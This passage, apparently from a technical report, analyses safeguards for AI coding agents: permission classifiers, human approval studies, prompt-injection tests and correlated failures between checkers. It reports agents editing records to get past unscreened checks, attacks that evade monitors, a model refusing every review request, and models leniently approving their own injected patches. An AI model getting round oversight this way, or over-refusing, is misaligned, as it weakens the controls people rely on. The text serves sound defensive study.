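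The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A model compared each action with the answer key and classified 142 as unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of those through. A person who checked 50 of the model's judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe | Missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
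| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

Unscreened file edits are one of two causes shown in the table for the gap between Anthropic's 17% and the 81% found here, and they account for the rise from 70% to 81%. The environments' records of jobs and stored files were inside the project folder, where auto mode allows edits without screening them. When the agent could not find the usual command for removing an object, it often edited the record instead. Anthropic exempts such edits because people can review them later, but that is little help if an edit takes effect at once.

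Most of the gap, from 17% to 70%, comes from actions that the classifier did check. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates are not directly comparable, because theirs comes from tasks built around unclear limits and Anthropic's from accidental overreach in real work. The classifier was more likely to flag commands that affected many objects than precise commands aimed at the wrong object, although differences between the tasks explain part of this pattern.

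Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. This result comes from one model on a deliberately difficult benchmark, so it does not predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

### When the request states its limits

Many of the limits in Ji and colleagues' answer key were not stated in the prompts, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt. The later study ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that reached the products' checkers, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any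 tool output. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

Because a checker cannot apply a limit that nobody has stated, Yang and colleagues added to each request one sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and component, then reran the checkers on the same recorded actions.

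| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each checker judged actions by its own product's agent, so the rows cannot be used to rank the products. The change within each row is more useful. The added sentence also changed the agents' behaviour. When they repeated the tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

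Much of the 81% in the earlier test therefore probably reflects missing information as well as poor judgement, though Yang and colleagues analysed their own runs, not those of Ji and colleagues. The improvement is also a best case, because the added sentences came from the answer key and so were complete. A real user may leave out an important limit.

The experiment also measured how hiding tool results affects a checker. In a separate test of ten model settings, with the limits stated, the checkers missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs when they saw only the commands, because a command contained a job's identifier but not its owner. They missed 4% when they could also read earlier tool outputs. Yang and colleagues did not place injected text in those outputs, so the test shows how much Anthropic's restriction weakens detection but not how much it protects the checker from injected text.

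A written limit on an agent's actions may make a probabilistic check unnecessary. If a team can state that the agent may delete only one person's files in the development environment, an administrator can often put the same limit into the agent's access token. The storage service would then enforce it exactly.

### Review by a second model

Using a stronger model did not consistently improve the checkers. Yang and colleagues sent the original requests to a stronger model from each product's supplier. Codex's checker then missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25.

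Claude Code's checker missed 10 of 24 cases, but only 1 with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The misses fell only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Among 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. A checker that has stopped working can therefore have a low miss rate, so the miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

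The verdicts also varied between runs. With its normal model, Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Codex's checker also made errors in how it combined its findings. It rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it correctly rated 76 actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A fixed rule that blocked every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped those 16, though it would still depend on the model's ratings.

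A second model can also review work after it is done. When a Claude Code subagent finishes in auto mode, the classifier checks its actions and its report, because the subagent may have read hostile text. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top, so the outcome again depends on the main agent's judgement.

A model that reviews code has to read more than auto mode's classifier does. To compare a patch with its specification, it has to read the patch and probably the issue, and either could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. Its approval alone should therefore not be enough to release the code. Auto mode's default rules similarly require the classifier to block the merge of a pull request that no person has approved.

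### Tests of the hardened version

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two later tests by outside companies. In the first, Apollo Research, a UK AI safety start-up, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier again with attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

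Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had studied, but results on unseen attacks suggest it also generalises. The 17% from March measured well-meant overreach, whereas Apollo's attacks were more malicious than what Claude does unprompted, so the 7% does not update that figure. In Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers, the classifier missed 11% of another set of dangerous commands.

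For the second test, on prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a checker | Successful attacks with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
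| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is mainly evidence about the models, because they resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had very little to prevent. A checker's effect is easier to see in Codex, where it reduced successful attacks by about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that checker.

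#### What zero successes can show

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.42%, with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. In the extreme case where each scenario either always works or never does, the test contains only 72 separate observations, and the upper limit rises to about 4% of such scenarios. Testing three models adds less evidence than it may seem to, because all three faced the same scenarios.

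The test is also too small to distinguish a very low success rate from zero. If each attack independently had a 0.1% chance of success, which is the single-attempt figure for Opus 4.7, a test of this size would still have a 49% chance of recording no successes.

These calculations assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but attackers look for attacks that work. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks tailored to its own weaknesses. The result is good evidence that attacks developed against one model carry over poorly to its successors, but much weaker evidence about how the current model would fare against an attacker who targets it directly.

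Anthropic's statements differ in confidence. Shortly before the results appeared, Cat Wu of Anthropic said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", as quoted by Willison. The documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found a way past auto mode. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode was "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

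### The "confusable deputy" argument

David C argued in December 2025 that such a guarantee may never be possible. The argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. A language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far.
2. An attacker can rephrase a malicious instruction in endless ways.
3. Therefore, no filter, marking or training can guarantee that every injection will fail.
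4. Developers should therefore treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". They should make attacks less likely and less damaging, and not use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The first step rests on a contrast with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A prompt has no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

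Low attack rates are consistent with this premise, because training can make a model behave as though the boundary existed in 99.9% of attempts without creating one. David C recommends designs that, like CaMeL, put the boundary outside the model.

The second step is true but does not by itself establish the third. Endless variations cannot all be tested, but this does not mean that any of them works, since a filter that rejected all text would stop every one. A guarantee would require a proof that covers every possible text. The argument therefore shows only that testing alone cannot establish a guarantee, which is enough to support the advice in the fourth step.

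The argument applies less directly to auto mode's classifier than to a text filter, because the classifier does not read the tool results that carry an injection. An attacker has to influence it through the commands the agent issues. This is harder, but the agent can express a harmful action in many different commands, so the classifier faces a similar problem.

The 2026 figures cast more doubt on the argument's tone than on its logic. David C writes that prompt injection may never be "properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI expressed a similar view the same month. An agent that fails in one attempt in five and an agent that fails in one in a thousand can both be confused, but the difference in failure rate matters to anyone deciding whether to use them.

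How much the remaining risk matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and what a success is worth. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, about 700 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. In the example task, anyone can open an issue, so an attacker can keep trying unless someone notices the failures. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason. The remaining risk may be acceptable for an agent with scoped access, but is much harder to accept for one that holds the deployment token.

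## Human approval

A person, rather than a classifier, can judge whether an agent's action should go ahead. Human approval was Claude Code's original safeguard, and in manual mode the harness still stops and asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. The harness can guarantee that the agent waits for an answer, but not that the user makes the right decision.

### The pause and the decision

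The pause for approval is deterministic enforcement, because the harness holds the action whatever the model outputs. It guarantees that the action won't run until someone approves it, as long as every route to the action passes through the approval prompt, no earlier approval already covers the action, and the agent can't answer the prompt itself.

The software also needs a rule for when nobody is there to answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's non-interactive runs now start in manual mode by default and deny every call that needs approval, unless the operator arranged approval in advance.

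The action that runs must also be the one the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approval screen that takes the tool, file and recipient from the software's record, not from the agent's description. The software checks again if any of these change after the review.

Requiring human approval does not ensure a good decision. The approver may misunderstand the request, lack the information to judge it, or click without reading. Careless clicks become more likely as requests accumulate and the approver pays less attention to each one, an effect called approval fatigue.

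### What a person can approve

The most common form of human approval covers a single command. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for running a project's tests, which contains the command `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite", and a question asking whether to proceed. In the example task, the developer would see little more before the new package's code ran. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 31 of 290 user reports of agents harming files, the approval prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

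The agent writes the descriptions of its own commands, so a hijacked agent could describe a harmful command as routine. Anthropic hides these descriptions from auto mode's classifier, but the user still sees them.

A plan is easier to judge because it describes the intended work as a whole. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. However, the approved plan doesn't limit what the agent does next. Approval switches the session to another permission mode, such as auto mode, and the plan then serves only as instructions to the model.

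A pull request shows finished work, and the reviewer can take time over it. A person reviewing a pull request caught Mythos 5's attempt to get malware into an open-source project. Deployment approval comes later. AWS recommends a separate sign-off after integration testing. The pipeline stops for this sign-off, notifies the approver and records who decided.

| What the person approves | What the person sees | What has already happened | What a wrong approval allows |
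|---|---|---|---|
| A command | The command's text and a short description | The earlier steps of the task | Anything the command and the programs it starts can do |
| A plan | A description of the intended changes | Reading and exploratory commands | Work towards the wrong goal |
| A pull request | The changed lines, with test and scan results | All of the agent's work, including any leak or damage on the way | A flaw in the shared code |
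| A deployment | A tested version and its results | The merge | A flaw that reaches customers |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* compares how products present approval requests. Requests to approve file edits often include a preview of the changes, and requests to approve plans often include a summary. Prompts to approve single commands are the most common, but they give the reviewer the least information.

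### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest test of command approval in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

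The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The study's design limits what these figures show. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval could not harm them, and they were probably less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

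Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people as they tired. People who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the difference. The study therefore supports approval fatigue but doesn't isolate its effect.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each refused.

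Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was choosing its own default and promotes auto mode as a way to run agents longer without interruption. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but he accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

In two smaller experiments, people refused harmful requests much more often. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

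| Experiment | Participants who approved each action | Harmful or unrequested actions shown to each | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | One in a whole coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The actions differed too. Some of Yan's were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and participants may have approved them because they liked the idea. But participants in both smaller experiments had nothing to do except judge requests, many of which should have been refused. For a developer at work, the prompts interrupt another task, and nearly all of them are harmless.

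The 13.6% catch rate therefore depends on the test conditions, which were fairly close to those of everyday coding. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

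Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The rate measures how rarely users object, so the tester study is better evidence of what they miss.

The 39% figure for plan rejections also needs careful interpretation, because a user who rejects a plan in Claude Code can stay in plan mode and tell the agent what to change. Many rejections are therefore probably corrections to the design rather than responses to danger. They do suggest that users read and evaluate plans, so plan approval may be good at catching misunderstood tasks, but there is no evidence here that it catches harmful commands.

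Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

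This fits the tester study, but users chose their own modes. If they used manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approvals were equally good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

### What developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share was highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

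Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a gap small enough to be due to chance). A team therefore can't assume that someone who reads every changed line also reads the commands that produced them. However, developers who inspected the changed lines did report reviewing some actions more closely, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

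Knowing about the risks was not associated with more care either. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The difference doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless, as some developers may rely more on watching the agent and interrupting it, which 57% of the respondents did.

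Anthropic sees a similar pattern in its usage data, where experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Users can interrupt an agent that is drifting from its task, but they can't react in time to stop a deletion or an upload that finishes in a second.

The survey measured self-reported habits, not mistakes. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without a close look can be reasonable. The survey also had no question about which actions respondents had already allowed in their settings.

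Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% believed they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. 77% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these reports are accurate, people decide how carefully to check a request by how risky it looks, which fails when a dangerous command looks ordinary.

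### Fewer requests

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask less often, for example by using a sandbox. *Approve What, Exactly? (2026)* simulated approvers who become more likely to say yes with each prompt, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important.

Yan's experiment shows that even this may not be enough. In one version, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and asked participants to approve the other 10, which included all 7 unrequested actions. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

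In another version, participants first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could allow the actions, forbid them or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions they had not requested, they approved 67% of them.

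These sessions show that users can give poor answers even to a short list of well-chosen questions. Cutting prompts might still help in a long coding session, since these sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to develop.

### Clear consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested whether reviewers make better decisions when they have better information. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

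They gave four groups of 20 people different versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
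| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but there were so few participants that this extra improvement could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

Better screens also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 50 approvals would take about 28 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. Detailed requests are therefore practical only if there are few of them.

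The facts shown to the reviewer also have to be correct. Hossain and colleagues supplied correct facts in their experiment, but in a real system a program has to work out the consequences by tracking where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, their program detected 89.2% of the violations, and the reviewer would get no explanation of the violations it missed.

### A reviewer who can judge the request

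Anthropic initially chose different safeguards for developers and for people without technical training. At launch, Claude Code could read freely but needed the user's approval to write, run shell commands or access the network, because its typical user can read a shell command and knows what deletion does. Claude Cowork's users do general office work and can't be expected to judge a command that searches for files and deletes every match, so Anthropic ran Cowork in a virtual machine, whose boundary doesn't depend on the user's understanding.

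Anthropic concludes from this that the strength of isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the agent. This principle is a good reason not to give office workers shell prompts, but the evidence on developers suggests that technical skill is not enough. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue among Claude Code's users within weeks of launch and added the sandbox in response. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands were also professionals.

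Judging an action doesn't always take technical skill, either. Yan's participants worked outside the software industry, but the prompts described actions in terms they understood, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. A non-technical user may be the best person to decide whether to send a document to a client, even if they are a poor judge of the command that sends it. So it matters whether the question suits the reviewer, as well as how skilled the reviewer is.

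Anthropic has since moved away from routine approval for both groups. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

### Stored approvals

Many approval prompts have an option to remember the answer. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command saves an allow rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Choosing it for a compound command can save up to five rules. Approval of a file edit lasts at most until the session ends.

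A stored approval turns a person's decision into a fixed rule, which the harness applies exactly even if the judgement behind it is out of date. Suppose the developer in the example had permanently approved the test command a month earlier. When the agent installs the new package and runs the tests, the command starts different code, but its text is the same, so no prompt appears in manual mode.

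NVIDIA advises that tools should never store approvals for actions that go beyond the sandbox's limits. In its example, a user lets the agent change a shell's start-up file for a good reason. If the tool remembers that approval, an attacker who later hijacks the agent can use it to plant code in the file. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A tool that learns from past answers could therefore stop asking about actions that people had approved without reading the request.

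Asking for approval every time conflicts with the aim of asking less often. NVIDIA's guidance avoids much of this conflict because ordinary work inside the project folder needs no approval. Without a sandbox, the same advice would mean a prompt for almost every command. Developers avoid those prompts by writing broad rules. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands.

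### Approval of irreversible actions

AWS recommends human approval for irreversible actions and for most pull requests, with closer review of riskier changes. The case for requiring approval for irreversible actions is strong, because the harm from a leak or a deletion without a backup can only be prevented beforehand.

The tester study measured frequent prompts for single commands, so it doesn't refute this recommendation. None of the experiments tested a rare deployment approval by someone whose job at that moment was to review it. But they do show that a person's approval doesn't guarantee that an action is safe. AWS likewise calls human review "a secondary control, not a guarantee".

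Human approval is worth requiring for a small number of serious actions that are sometimes right, if the approver understands the consequences and has time to consider them, and if other safeguards would still limit the damage from a wrong decision. If an action is never right, a ban that no approval can override is better, such as Google's limit on large purchases or NVIDIA's company-wide bans.

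This also explains why Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, even though it reports that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. That figure comes from people answering prompts in the middle of other work, while the advice is to review a particular change deliberately. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. Even the classifier's 11% miss rate in the August study is hard to accept when one miss could take down a production system.

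A person may also have information that the classifier lacks. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the out-of-scope actions broke limits that nobody had written down. An engineer responsible for a production system may know that another team is using a database, or that a release has to wait until Monday, even if neither fact appears in the session.

However, high stakes alone don't make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Nobody has shown that deliberate review of production changes catches more than the classifier's 89%, so it makes sense to use both. Claude Code allows this, because a rule that requires approval for a command still produces a prompt in auto mode.

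Such a rule matches the text of a command, so it may miss a deployment that the agent starts another way. In the example task, it would be safer to keep the deployment token in the release pipeline and have the pipeline wait for approval. The agent could then work in its sandbox without asking about each command, and the person responsible for the release would get one request with the changed lines and test results attached.

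## How reliable a combination of safeguards is

Teams rarely depend on a single safeguard. In the example task, a sandbox, a classifier, code checks and a reviewer might all stand between the stranger's issue and a release. It is tempting to multiply their miss rates: if two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they should miss 1%. This is correct only if they fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. The general rule is:

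share missed by both = m₁ × m₂|₁

Here m₁ is the first safeguard's miss rate, and m₂|₁ is the second's miss rate on actions the first missed. For independent safeguards, m₂|₁ equals m₂, the second's ordinary miss rate. If the second misses everything the first misses, it adds nothing.

Adding safeguards increases false alarms, because a harmless action has to get past every safeguard that can block it. If two independent checkers each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, together they block almost 4%. An extra safeguard can therefore make an agent less useful without making it much safer.

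### People and a classifier on the same commands

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers, so it is possible to check whether the two catch commands independently. Anthropic reports the totals, how many commands only the testers caught, and how many only the classifier caught. The number both caught and the number both missed follow by subtraction.

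| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 937 commands, or 89.0%. Adding the testers' refusals raises this to 943, or 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the combined catch rate would have been:

1 − (116 / 1,053) × (910 / 1,053) = 90.5%

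Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If testers' refusals were independent of the classifier's decisions, testers would have refused about 16 of the allowed commands instead of 6. If the 1,053 cases were separate observations, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one study in 100. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

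A weak safeguard adds little to a strong one, even when the two fail independently. If the testers' failures had been fully independent of the classifier's, the testers would still have added only 1.5 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate, because they missed 86% of the commands.

The study compared the two side by side, whereas a real system would use them in sequence. A person would then see only the commands that the classifier had let through, and might read them more carefully because there were fewer, or less carefully because the classifier had already approved them.

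### Rules and models fail on different actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether different kinds of gate fail independently. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and four more were language models.

The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the harmful actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two models that each missed 10.5%, the expected figure was 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both, so the second model caught only about half of what the first had missed.

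Choosing models from different companies did not reduce the overlap in what they missed. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shared misses with the American models about as often as models from one company did with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors across companies, although it found more of them among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured, to some actions being hard for any model to judge.

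A gate's own miss rate is a poor measure of what it adds to a combination. An extra set of rules cut the rule gate's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but any three of the models together already caught every action the new rules caught. A team therefore has to test the whole combination to find out what a new safeguard contributes.

These results support pairing rules with a model, but they do not show that the two fail independently in general. The developers of the rules had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the remaining set, which included cloud identities and build systems, the rules missed 52.9%. A gate that misses half of risky actions, independently of its partner, only halves what its partner lets through. On a set of risky commands from another team, every gate missed most cases, and the rules and models shared more of their misses.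 No attacker in these tests adapted to the gates, whereas a real one would look for actions that both miss. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the protection layers around agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

### One model reviewing another

Code review by a model has the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a system that relies on two models disagreeing flags nothing when they agree, even if both have made the same error.

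The overlap is greatest when a model reviews its own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old Python code and then checked whether its behaviour had changed. Together they caught about 68% of the unintended changes, but one model caught none of its own. Several models correctly explained the language difference that had broken their code and then concluded that the code still worked.

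*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently if it appears as their own earlier turn. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a patch it had written under the influence of a prompt injection. In a coding test, the model gave a working patch a higher rating than a failing one in 99% of pairs when it saw them in a new conversation, but in only 89% when it rated each patch in the same response that produced it. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

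A fresh conversation removes most of this bias, but not the gaps in the model's knowledge. AWS therefore recommends a separate session and, where practical, a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come partly from GPT-5.4's ability.

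A second model that is allowed to rewrite code can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reviewer models received solutions to 116 programming problems but could not run anything. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's solutions and broke 5. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Opus 4.7's solutions and broke 13, which lowered the share that passed from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Opus reviewed its own work, it repaired 3 solutions and broke 3. A reviewer that can only object would not break working code, although some of these mistakes would probably become false alarms.

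*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. It concedes that models from the same family may share blind spots, and proposes that several different agents must all approve a change. This helps to the extent that the agents overlook different flaws. In Song's test, the mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors.

### Isolation can hide activity from monitoring

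One safeguard can also stop another from working. Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on a computer for signs of an attack. This software cannot monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic acknowledges that retrieving event logs afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring.

The logs may also be sparse. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that Cowork's activity is missing from Anthropic's audit logs, compliance interface and data exports, even for enterprise customers. The remaining record, a telemetry export, omits prompts and tool names by default.

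A monitoring tool's catch rate on ordinary laptops therefore doesn't apply inside the virtual machine, where the tool may catch nothing. Multiplying the two safeguards' separate miss rates would not account for this. Using the virtual machine can still be worthwhile, because it prevents access to the rest of the computer, while monitoring only detects it. But from inside the virtual machine, the agent can still cause harms that monitoring might have caught, such as uploading a user's documents through an allowed domain. Logging the agent's traffic at the proxies and gateways it has to pass through would restore some visibility.

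### The case for deterministic enforcement first

Most frameworks use both rules and models because the two have different weaknesses. Putting deterministic enforcement first means setting fixed limits that no model can override, and letting models and people decide within them.

A low miss rate makes an event less frequent but doesn't rule it out, as a guarantee does. If the deployment token is out of the agent's reach, the agent cannot use it, however many sessions it runs. A classifier that stops 99.9% of attempts to use the token will let one through if there are enough attempts.

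Attackers can make those attempts. An attack that fails against a model once may succeed later, partly because the model's verdicts vary between runs, whereas a rule blocks the same action every time. But an attacker can also search for a gap in a rule, and an attack that uses the gap will work every time. The argument therefore holds only while the rule's conditions are met.

The acceptable miss rate also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. A 1% miss rate may be fine for deletions of test files, but not for hostile releases to every customer, because a single miss would expose them all. Díaz and colleagues value policy engines because they reliably limit the worst case and because people can test and audit them. They consider defences that rely on a model to be inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

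Rules can also be faster and more precise when the condition is simple. In tests by Hegelich and colleagues, a small language model blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of harmless actions, and it typically took 142 milliseconds to decide. Their operating-system checks blocked 94% of attacks with no false alarms and took about 0.03 milliseconds. The comparison favours rules because the model was small. Auto mode's much stronger classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's March test.

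#### Rules lack context

Díaz and colleagues also give the main objection to rules. A rule may block legitimate work or allow something harmful in cases its writers did not foresee, and complete rules are hard to write for an agent that can take a vast range of actions.

The objection applies most to coarse rules. Hegelich and colleagues tried a simple rule that restricted the agent once it had read untrusted data, and it rejected 10 of 12 harmless workflows. Their more detailed tracking of where data came from rejected none, but precise rules take more work to write and maintain. The objection hardly applies to blocking access that the task never needs, such as the deployment token during a bug fix.

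#### People switch strict controls off

A safeguard does nothing while it is off, and developers often loosen permission checks. Anthropic published figures for Claude Code from June 2026:

- 5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that allows any shell command.
- Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.
- 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.
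- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The share of users with an allow rule for the shell was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

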